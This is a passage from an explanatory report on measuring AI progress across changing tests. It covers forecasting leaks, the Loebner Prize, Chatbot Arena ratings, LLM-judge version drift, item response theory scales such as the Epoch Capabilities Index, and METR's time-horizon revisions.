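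Leaks can also be too subtle for such checks. Jenkins and Cardei had an AI model write briefings for 40 past questions, then gave the briefings to seven forecasting models. When the writing model had access to the outcome but was instructed not to reveal it, the briefings raised the forecasters' average probability for the correct answer from 52% to 69%. Briefings written without access to the outcome raised it only to 57%. A search for explicit leaks had flagged fewer than 2% of the briefings written with access. Some of the difference may not come from leaks, because decisive facts often emerge late and a model without access to the outcome may miss them.

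Small leaks matter because the leading forecasters' scores are so close. If a system would normally have a Brier score of 0.10 and leaks give it the answers to 5% of the questions, its score improves by 0.005. That is slightly more than Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions.

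## Chatbot contests, where the judges change too

Chatbot contests rely on people to decide which program is best or most human, whereas forecasting tournaments check predictions against events. Different people may judge the same conversation differently. A new round can bring new questions, new judges and new human competitors, so a change in score may come from any of these.

### The Loebner Prize

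The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest, held from 1991 to 2019, for the program that seemed most human in typed conversation. It was based on a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and decides which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, judges would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

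In the first rounds, each entrant chose a topic, and judges had to keep to it and avoid trick questions. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) reports that the ten judges of 1991 ranked six programs and two people from least to most human, then drew a line between machines and humans. Five judges rated the winning program as human. Three rated a woman who discussed Shakespeare as a machine, at least one of them because she knew so much.

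Some of these errors were connected. Equipment failures had kept two other people out of the contest, and the judges knew only that at least two humans were taking part. A judge who mistook one of the two remaining people for a machine therefore had to call some program human. One organiser thought this could have happened in two cases.

The organisers lifted the limit on topics in 1995, but the format kept changing:

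| Round | Format | Length of a test | Judges per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | One partner at a time, fixed topic | About 7 minutes | 10 |
| 2003 | One partner at a time, any topic | 5 minutes | 9 |
| 2004–2007 | Program and person side by side | Over 20 minutes | 4 |
| 2008 | Side by side | 5 minutes | 12 |
| 2011 | Side by side | About 25 minutes | 4 |
| 2019 | Public talks to known chatbots, with no human rivals | Open, over four days | Members of the public and a jury |

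The highest score any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006, and Shah and Warwick (2008), in *Turing Test*, wrote that the machines seemed to be getting worse. Shah (2009), in *2008 Loebner Prize*, blames the move from short one-to-one conversations to long side-by-side ones, but that move came between 2003 and 2004, so it cannot explain a fall after 2004. In 2006 a new system began showing judges each letter as the other side typed it, which might explain some of the fall.

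The change of judges might also explain it. With four judges a year, one generous judge can raise the highest score. According to Shah, only one person had judged twice, in 2001 and 2006, and the format was different each time.

Shah, Warwick and colleagues, in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, later compared the two formats using the same five programs. Judges misidentified the machine in 8 of 60 side-by-side tests (13%). In 30 one-to-one tests, the judges took it for a human five times and were unsure twice (23% in all). The researchers concluded that the side-by-side test is harder for machines. That is plausible, but the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points and shrinks to 3 points if the two unsure verdicts are not counted as errors.

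### Three judges out of twelve

In 2008 a program called Elbot fooled 3 of its 12 judges, or 25%, which Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?* describes as the closest any program had come to Turing's 30%. Fooling one more judge would have raised its score to 33%. The 95% confidence interval for Elbot's true rate runs from about 5% to 57%, and 25% is probably a slight overestimate because Elbot was the best of several finalists.

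The best programs fooled 5 of 10 judges in 1991, 3 of 12 in 2008 and none of 4 in 2011. These are too few judges to establish a decline, since a program that fools a quarter of all judges would still fool none of four about 32% of the time. The conversations had also become longer and less restricted. Even if nothing else changed, each round would need about 170 judges for a rise from 25% to 35% to be twice its standard error.

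The human rivals also affect the results. In 2008, one judge mistook a program called Eugene for the human and its rival, a non-native English speaker, for the machine. The judge might have decided differently if Eugene had been paired with someone else.

In 2011 the organisers ran the contest twice in one day with the same four programs, first with adult judges and then with schoolboys, who had only 10 minutes for each test. University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) gives the average ranks, where 1 is best:

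| Program | Adult judges | Junior judges |
|---|---|---|
| Rosette | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Zoe | 2.25 | 2 |
| ChipVivant | 3 | 2.75 |
| Tutor | 3.25 | 2 |

The junior judges ranked the adults' winner last and the adults' last choice joint first. Each panel had only four judges, so some of this difference may be chance.

### Scoring the answers one by one

The organisers also needed a way to choose the finalists, and this changed too. In 2008 people interrogated thirteen programs one-to-one and scored their conversation. In 2011 there were again thirteen entries, but the organisers gave each one the same 20 questions:

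1. The organisers marked every answer with 1, 0.5 or 0, and dropped the four weakest programs.
2. For each question, 12 staff and students saw the answers of the remaining nine programs, without their names, and picked the four most human.
3. The four programs with the most votes went to the final.

Rosette came first with 18.0% of the votes. A program that every voter picked every time would have received 25%, so voters picked Rosette's answers about 72% of the time. Tutor took the last spot in the final with 12.3%, ahead of Mitsuku with 11.8%. If everyone used all their votes, the margin was about four votes out of 960.

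Vote shares always add up to 100%, so they cannot show overall progress. If every program had improved equally since 2010, the shares would have stayed the same.

By 2018 the organisers were giving each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum of 40. Points can show progress, but only if the questions are equally hard and the marking is consistent. These examples come from Martin (2018), in *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts*:

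| Question | Program | Answer, in short | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who said "I have a dream"? | Aidan | Martin Luther King Jr. | 2 |
| | Tutor | Not sure who | 2 |
| | Momo | Doesn't know who | 1 |
| How many letters are in "abracadabra"? | Mitsuku | 11 | 2 |
| | Aidan | 26 | 0 |
| When might I need to know how many times a wheel has rotated? | Mitsuku | "At time t" | 0 |

Tutor and Momo admitted ignorance in much the same way, but Tutor got twice as many points for it. Tutor came first with 27 points, two more than Mitsuku, which later won the final. About nine of Tutor's points came from answers that gave no information, such as that it is impolite to ask someone's age.

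The questions also differed greatly in difficulty. At least ten of the eleven programs got full marks for stating or politely withholding their age, and at least ten scored zero on the question about the wheel. If the organisers had replaced the age question with one as hard as the wheel question, nearly every total would have dropped by two points.

Some questions were almost anchor items. In 2010 the organisers asked how many letters are in the alphabet, in 2011 how many are in "banana", and in 2018 how many are in "abracadabra". But the scoring had changed from votes to points, and entrants could prepare for such questions because the organisers published old ones and announced in 2011 that the new ones would be similar.

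The transcripts from 2011 and 2018 survive, so one panel could score both sets of answers without knowing their dates, much as NIST rescored old translations. This would remove the effect of changing judges, but the questions would still differ.

### Would new questions have stopped the tricks?

Shieber, who was a referee in 1991, complained that the contest rewarded tricks. The winner, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as the topic, so replies that made no sense could pass for whimsy. His program often repeated the judge's words with the pronouns swapped, a technique from the 1960s.

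After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how to expose the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting for the program to repeat it, but the rule against trick questions prohibited this. The program's approach won again in 1992 with the topic "men vs. women".

Shieber compares the prize to an imaginary yearly contest in human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner has springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, nobody has time to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs.

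New questions could not have prevented this, because the judges were already making up their own questions and Weintraub's program did not depend on having them in advance. But new questions are good at exposing stored answers. In 2008 one program prompted judges to ask whether an orange or the moon is larger, and it failed when a judge asked about a house and a mouse instead.

Judges can expose evasion only if they are free to repeat a question, follow it up or ask something odd. Lifting the limit on topics in 1995 helped but did not solve the problem, and Weintraub won again that year. Elbot's developer told The Independent that the program tried to dominate conversations to keep them away from subjects it could not handle.

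### How Chatbot Arena rates models

On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a user types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The questions and judges change even faster than in the Loebner Prize. But the site has collected millions of votes, and the same model is paired with many others, which makes it possible to link models from different dates.

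The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose model B beats an old model, A, in two votes out of three, which makes B twice as strong as A. The site later retires A and adds a new model, C, which beats B in three votes out of four and is therefore three times as strong as B. C is then six times as strong as A and should beat it in six votes out of seven, or 86%, even though voters never compared the two.

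The published ratings use a logarithmic scale on which a tenfold difference in strength is 400 points, so B is about 120 points above A, and C is 191 above B and 311 above A. In practice, a computer fits the ratings of all models to all the votes at once.

B is an anchor system here. The calculation assumes that B's strength relative to other models does not depend on the prompts or the voters, both of which change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-English prompts rose from 24% of the total in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Suppose B is poor at Russian and C is good at it. If Russian prompts become common, C will beat B more often, and C's estimated lead over A will grow even if A is just as good at Russian.

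Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. When they retired one model before the mix of tasks changed, the final ranking differed from the one they got when they kept all four.

Retiring too many models can also break the chain of opponents that connects them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. In another simulation, a shortage of common opponents put four of seven models in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues did not show that the shortage was this severe on the real site, where old votes still connect retired models to the models they faced.

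### Private tests and the best of many versions

Singh and colleagues found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only one. From January to March 2025, they counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was preparing to release its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 including the site's separate image leaderboard. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified the anonymous models by asking each one who had made it.

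Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, so the gap between the identical copies could easily be due to chance. Some of the gap between the different versions may reflect a real difference in performance.

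They also simulated the gain from choosing the best version, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. By Arena's own analysis, luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. Arena also said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024.

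The operators' figure is a more realistic estimate of the gain from luck alone. Picking the best of ten versions would add 100 points only if their ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points, several times the sampling error in Cohere's experiment. Versions that vary this much must differ in quality, at least as voters judge it.

If the site pools old and new votes, fresh votes on new prompts gradually remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. An excess of 11 points from 3,000 votes falls to about 7 after 2,000 fresh votes and to about 1 after 27,000. Using only the fresh votes would remove the excess immediately. Arena said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the site would label the model's rating provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

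Fresh prompts do not remove a gain that comes from suiting the voters' taste. In April 2025 the operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a special version customised to please people (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added Meta's public version. The special version would have kept its advantage on new prompts from the same kind of user.

Arena's operators defend optimising for voters, and The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This is reasonable if the rating only measures what Arena's users like, but the rating is misleading if people read it as a measure of general ability or if the public gets a different model from the one voters rated.

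Some prompts also repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 came back word for word in January. When they trained a small model without Arena data, it won 23.5% of comparisons with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site. When 70% of the training data came from Arena, it won 49.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena objects that this was not a test on the live site and that an AI model judged the answers instead of people.

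### When the judge is a language model

AI judges are cheap, but companies keep replacing the models with newer versions. To test how this affects scores, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score research proposals adapted from submissions to machine-learning conferences.

- The new Qwen was more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations.
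- The new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so its average changed little.
- The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each.

Newer judges were therefore not always stricter. If a contest had used each judge to select the best 30% of proposals, changing the version would have replaced 37%, 39% and 59% of the selection respectively. Some proposals would have been replaced even without a version change, because the same version gives different scores when it judges twice. The version change itself accounted for 12, 35 and 14 percentage points of the replacement.

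Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on a small set of anchor items before using it, which takes about 200 calls to the models. The organiser applies these tests in order:

| Test | If the answer is yes | Old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new judge give over half the items one score, or barely separate sound items from flawed ones? | Do not use the new judge | Nobody can link them to the new scores |
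| Do the two versions' rankings agree less than each version agrees with itself on a second try? | Have the new judge score the old entries again, or keep the old judge | The organiser must recompute them |
| Do the versions put more than 10% of the items on opposite sides of the pass mark? | Fit a conversion on the anchor items | The organiser can adjust them |

The second case needs new scores because no formula can convert the old ones when the new judge ranks the entries differently. If the old judge gave two entries 6 points each and the new judge gives them 5 and 8, any formula based only on the old score would give both entries the same result.

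The data do not clearly separate cases where scores can be adjusted from those where they must be recomputed. Zhang and Yang treat Qwen's effect mainly as a change in the level of scores, which an organiser could adjust for. But on the larger set of proposals, all three pairs of judges fail the ranking test, including the pair with Qwen. A conversion could correct most of Qwen's average shift, but it explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. Adjusted scores may therefore be adequate for comparing the averages of two rounds but not for comparing two entrants.

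The check can also underestimate a shift. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchor items and by 0.73 on the larger set. They chose the thresholds after seeing some of the data and present them only as a proposal. The results also depend on the task, so an organiser has to run the check on the contest's own material. In code reviews, for example, the new Mistral could still separate good from bad.

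Recomputing old scores requires the old answers, so organisers need to save every entry in full. The old judge is easiest to keep if it is an open-weight model, because a company can withdraw or alter a commercial one.

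## Statistical scales that join changing tests of AI models

ForecastBench links entrants through shared questions, and Chatbot Arena through shared opponents. For tests with right and wrong answers, the usual tool is *item response theory*, a family of statistical models first developed for educational testing. These models estimate the entrants' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of answers.

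### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter version describes each item with two numbers. The probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the entrant's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates weaker entrants from stronger ones. An entrant whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. For example:

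| Item | Entrant with ability 0 | Entrant with ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −1, a = 1) | 73% | 88% |
| Hard (b = 1, a = 1) | 27% | 50% |
| Hard and sharper (b = 1, a = 2) | 12% | 50% |

If *a* is 1 for every item, this is Chatbot Arena's formula with the item as the model's opponent, and the model wins by answering correctly.

Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so a computer looks for the values that best explain the answers. Items with high discrimination count for more. Suppose a test has four items of difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with 0.5. One model gets only the two high-discrimination items right, and another gets only the other two. Both score 50%, but their most likely abilities are about 0.9 and −0.9. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, warns that such differences easily lead to misinterpretation if evaluators don't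 explain what they mean by capability.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

The formula depends on ability only through *a*(θ − *b*). All the predictions stay the same if an analyst adds 10 to every ability and difficulty, or doubles them all and halves every discrimination. The answers therefore cannot determine where zero is or how large a unit is, and the analyst has to choose both.

Organisers commonly set the entrants' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Doing this separately each year hides progress, as does standardising search scores against each year's entrants.

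Shared models or shared items fix this. Suppose two models take both the old test and the new one:

| | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shared model 2 | 2 | 0 |
| New model | ? | 1.5 |

The two shared models are 2 units apart on the old scale and 1 unit apart on the new one, so the conversion is old = 2 × new + 2. This gives the new model a score of 5 on the old scale, even though it never took the old test. A single shared model would have been enough to set the zero point but not the size of the unit.

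The new model's score is sensitive to errors because the new model is better than both shared models. If the first shared model had scored −1.2 on the new scale, the new model would get 4.5 instead of 5. This problem usually arises in AI because the models people most want to place are stronger than any that took the old test.

Some scales have a unit with a direct meaning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a scale on which a 200-point gain triples a model's odds of solving a task. A model with a 50% chance would have a 75% chance if it scored 200 points higher, and a 90% chance if it scored 400 points higher. Using this scale, CAISI estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

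### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis index averages scores, but the ECI estimates how hard each benchmark is and adjusts for it. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation:

1. Epoch AI collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of them.
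2. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after normalisation, fall between 10% and 90%.
3. A computer estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, all at once. The formula is the one above, with the benchmark's slope in place of *a* and the model's percentage score in place of the probability.
4. Epoch AI shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

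The calculation does not use release dates or training costs, so a rising trend is a finding and not an assumption.

Models tested on both benchmarks connect them. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 90% on the old one and 20% on the new one. By the formula, the model's capability is 22 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 14 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 36 points harder. A later model is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 50%. It is 14 points more capable than the first model and should score about 97% on the old benchmark.

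In practice the slopes are unknown too, and they vary a lot. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. To estimate a slope, Epoch AI needs results from models of different strengths, including some with middling scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to the paper, the method may overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well.

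Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that new results can change the score of an old model that nobody has retested, because the computer estimates everything together. Only the two reference models keep fixed scores. In the data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, with a range from 146.6 to 152.6, while GPT-5 scores exactly 150, with no range. Fixing GPT-5's score moves the uncertainty about its ability into the other models' ranges without reducing it.

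Working with whole benchmarks also creates a weighting problem. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, that benchmark would count about twice, even though no model's answers had changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges this. A contest with new items every year would also count multiple times if each year were entered as a separate benchmark, but entering all the years as one benchmark would assume that the difficulty never changed.

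The same paper tested whether the scale could detect faster progress. In simulations where the rate of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two to three months. But in simulations with no change, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On real data, the method found that progress became 1.95 times as fast from about April 2024. Given the rate of false alarms, that result needs support from other evidence.

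A model's place on the scale is less certain when few test results link it to other models. NIST, which CAISI is part of, gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a wider uncertainty range for cyber capability than it gave other models because the estimate came from one benchmark with 41 tasks. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI covers about 300 models, but according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes, that version shares too few results with the public index for the two to be compared directly.

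### Adding new tests without moving the old scores

Recalculating everything whenever a benchmark arrives means that published scores keep shifting. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (April 2026), avoid this with *fixed parameter calibration*, a method that educational testers already used:

1. A group of reference models answers every item in a first dataset, and a computer estimates the items' parameters.
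2. The computer sorts the items into groups with similar parameters and picks the most typical item from each group. These are the anchor items, and their parameters never change again.
3. When a second dataset arrives, the computer estimates its items' parameters while keeping those of the old anchors fixed. This puts the new items on the old scale. It then picks anchors from the new dataset as well.
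4. A new model answers only the anchors from all the datasets so far. The computer estimates its abilities from these answers and predicts its score on each full dataset.

Nobody has to rerun an old model when a new dataset is added, and the model's old ability estimate remains valid. Exam boards also rely on repeated questions, but they mostly convert total scores, while this method places every item on the scale.

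Habba and colleagues tried the method on two collections. The Open LLM Leaderboard collection covered 395 models and six datasets. The MMLU collection covered 428 models on a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, each treated as a separate dataset. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted scores were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The error did not grow noticeably as they added datasets.

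For comparison, a plain average over 100 random questions would miss by about 4 points for a model with a true score near 60%. The advantage in ranking models is smaller. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Anchors per dataset | Leaderboard, random questions | Leaderboard, fixed calibration | MMLU, random questions | MMLU, fixed calibration |
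|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | – | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The high figures for MMLU with 100 anchors per subject are less impressive because those anchors make up about 40% of the questions across all 57 subjects. Some subjects have only 100 questions, so the anchors are the whole test.

When Habba and colleagues used the items with the highest discrimination as anchors, the errors were much larger, because those items covered only a narrow part of the range. On the leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at around 100, although 25 were enough for MMLU. A contest would therefore need at least dozens of models that have answered every item, many more than most organisers can run.

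This was also an easier problem than linking a secret test over several years. The datasets were public, and Habba and colleagues added them in random order. In a real series, the later tests are usually harder and the later models stronger. Eventually new models answer nearly all the old anchors correctly, so those anchors can no longer measure the new models' ability. A random order spreads easy and hard datasets evenly along the series, so the study does not show how well the method works when tests get steadily harder. The anchors also never change, so they have more time to leak.

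### Models that can sit every test, until they disappear

An AI model makes a good anchor system, like the frozen search engines at TREC, if the tester gives it no memory between sessions. Its parameters stay the same while it takes a test, so it can take any number of tests without learning from them. An exam board cannot use the same pupil as a fixed standard, because the pupil learns and forgets.

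This works only while the tester can run the same model. The evaluation group METR faced this limit when it changed its best-known measurement in January 2026. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR finds it with a curve like the one in item response theory, but measures difficulty by human working time.

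For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. It re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models from the old version. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, and some had been far from the frontier. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR had run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before those models were withdrawn.

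The software around a model is also part of the anchor. METR moved to a new testing platform when it revised its tasks, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both platforms. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old platform. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, although neither the model nor the tasks had changed. METR attributes most of the total change between versions to the tasks and to chance, but an organiser who keeps the model but not its software can easily mistake the effect of a new platform for a change in difficulty.

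A company can also alter a hosted model without changing its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimates the parameters of more than 5,000 safety questions from the answers of 192 models, and uses the estimates, among other things, to detect when a model has changed. An organiser could ask each anchor model a few of these questions before a round and check whether its answers still fit its earlier results.

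Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, recommends rerunning a fixed panel of open-weight models whenever a test changes. Of the 62 models in Costa's audit, 35 are open-weight, but none of these has a time horizon on METR's current version. METR measured some open-weight models on the old version, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Open-weight models also trail the best commercial ones, so a panel of them would require extrapolation at the top of the scale.

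### Seven models between two versions

METR's announcement gives old and new time horizons for seven models:

| Model | Old version (minutes) | New version (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
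| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new version of METR's test, the weakest models' time horizons fell and the others' rose, so progress looks faster. Since 2023, the best models' time horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old version and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Costa fitted a line through the old and new time horizons of seven shared models, with both on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which would be easy to correct. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% range from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, two models whose old horizons differ by a factor of 16 differ by a factor of about 28 on the new version.

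This result depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. The figures in the table give a slope of about 1.26, which may differ from Costa's because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Without the two GPT-4 models, the other five give a slope of about 1.03, close to a simple shift. But the 95% range for those five is about 0.6 to 1.5, which is consistent with either slope. Costa removed one model at a time and got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, but that check misses this problem because it always leaves at least one GPT-4 model in place.

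Costa calculates that, with seven models and this much noise, a departure from 1 must be about 25% for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a departure of 10% would take about 31 shared models. A similar calculation for MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, gives 23. These numbers apply if the new shared models are as noisy and as spread out as the old ones. An organiser who chose models from across the range might need fewer. METR's old version had only 33 models, so 31 would have been nearly all of them, including those it could no longer run.

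The result of the MMLU comparison also depends heavily on the choice of scale. For the six models that had taken both tests, Costa got a slope of 0.976 on the item response theory scale, 1.312 in percentage points and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. An analyst could conclude from the same twelve scores that the new test is only harder, or that it also widens the differences between models.

METR is running out of tasks at the top of its scale, and more shared models would not fix that. The new version has 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR has timed people on only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

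### Too few models, and too many relatives

AI evaluators often have a few dozen models and thousands of questions, whereas educational testers usually have thousands of pupils and perhaps 50 questions. The models' abilities also tend to form clusters. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well item response theory works under these conditions. They simulated answers using realistic item parameters and abilities from six widely used benchmarks, then tested how well four estimation methods recovered the true values under 18,000 combinations of conditions.

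The traditional methods sometimes could not handle the largest benchmarks. The faster methods could, but their rankings and their estimates for individual items could be unreliable when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. An analyst who switches to a faster program because the traditional one fails may therefore get plausible but wrong results.

Testing a large number of models may not help much if many are variants of each other. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of family and size among them. Related models tend to share training data, so they probably fail on many of the same questions. If 100 models came from ten families of ten, and the errors of any two models in the same family had a correlation of 0.5, the 100 models would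 be only about as useful for estimating an average as 18 unrelated ones.

The same study split its models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated every question's difficulty once from each group. The two sets of estimates agreed very closely, with a correlation of 0.992. But both groups contained models from the same families, so this does not show that the same questions would be hard for a new family. Habba and colleagues took their models from the same leaderboard, so their 100 reference models may also include many from the same families. All seven models in METR's table came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

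### More than one kind of ability

The two-parameter formula assumes that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that real models also differ in which items they do relatively well on. For example, Claude models scored higher than the ECI predicted on a programming benchmark, but several of them scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

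This distorts the scale when the mix of tests changes, much as a growing share of Russian prompts could distort Chatbot Arena's ratings. If the only model that took both an old general test and a new programming test is unusually good at programming, the new test looks easier than it is, and later models score too low on the scale.

The obvious solution is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four and puts groups of people on the same scales. A single scale could not describe both people and models, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern.

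Estimating four abilities takes much more data than estimating one, and only 6% of the possible scores existed. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities that explained the scores equally well. To get a stable set, the researchers had to assume that expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones at everything, and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently, and some forecasts of when AI would overtake them shifted by months or years as a result.

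The second assumption is awkward in a scale for measuring progress, because when a new model has few scores, some of its measured improvement comes from the assumption. The effect is mild, and strong data can override it. The clearest case is the fourth ability, which covers older question-and-answer tests. Nobody had run a frontier model on the tests that best define this ability, so recent models' positions came from the assumption instead of results. The researchers left the ability out of their forecasts for this reason. They also suggest running the old tests on current models, which would cost little and would replace the assumption with data.

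### When an anchor has leaked

None of these formulas can distinguish knowing an answer from being able to work it out. Take anchors with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and a new model with an ability of 0. It should get 50% of them right, but some have leaked and it gets 60%. The effect depends on what the analyst has fixed:

- If the anchors' difficulty is fixed, as in fixed parameter calibration, the model appears to have an ability of 0.41 instead of 0.
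- If other results have already fixed the model's ability at 0, the anchors appear to have become easier, with a difficulty of −0.41.

In the first case the error spreads to the new items. Suppose their true difficulty is 1, so the model gets 27% of them right. The analyst, who believes the model's ability is 0.41, concludes that the items' difficulty is 1.41. Any later model that takes only the new items is then also rated 0.41 too high, even if it never saw a leaked question, as in the exam example.

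Testing an unchanged older model can expose the error. If its ability is also 0 and it finished training before the leak, it still answers 50% of the anchors and 27% of the new items correctly. Its scores put the difficulty of the new items at 1. The gap between this estimate and the 1.41 from the other model is a reason to suspect a leak, though the two models might simply have different strengths.

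If only some of the anchor questions have leaked, an analyst can find them by testing each question separately. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does this for questions whose difficulty changes in translation. It aligns the scales using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages, then tests whether the difficulty of each remaining question has shifted by more than chance would explain. An organiser could apply the same method to older and newer models instead of languages. A few leaked questions would stand out because they had become easier only for the newer models. The method would not detect a leak that affected all the questions equally, because the newer models would just appear more capable.

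Anchor models can be contaminated as well. If an old model trained on the old test but not on the new one, it scores lower on the new one, which makes newer models look better than they are, as an ageing model does on ForecastBench. This is a particular risk for scales built from public benchmarks, and Epoch AI accepts that the ECI can overestimate models whose developers optimised for certain benchmarks. The cleanest anchor is a model that finished training before anyone wrote either test, but such a model may be so far behind the frontier that it fails nearly every new item and cannot link the tests.

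## Refreshing the tests of frontier AI models

CASP collects its entries in one season and then closes until the next round. Tests of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, can rarely close between rounds, because companies release new models all year. Between 8 December 2025 and 15 April 2026, the coding test SWE-rebench (2026) added new models to its leaderboard on seven dates, about once every three weeks.

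Testing a hosted model also shows its developer the questions. Companies release models so often that a question can pass through several companies' servers within weeks of its first use.

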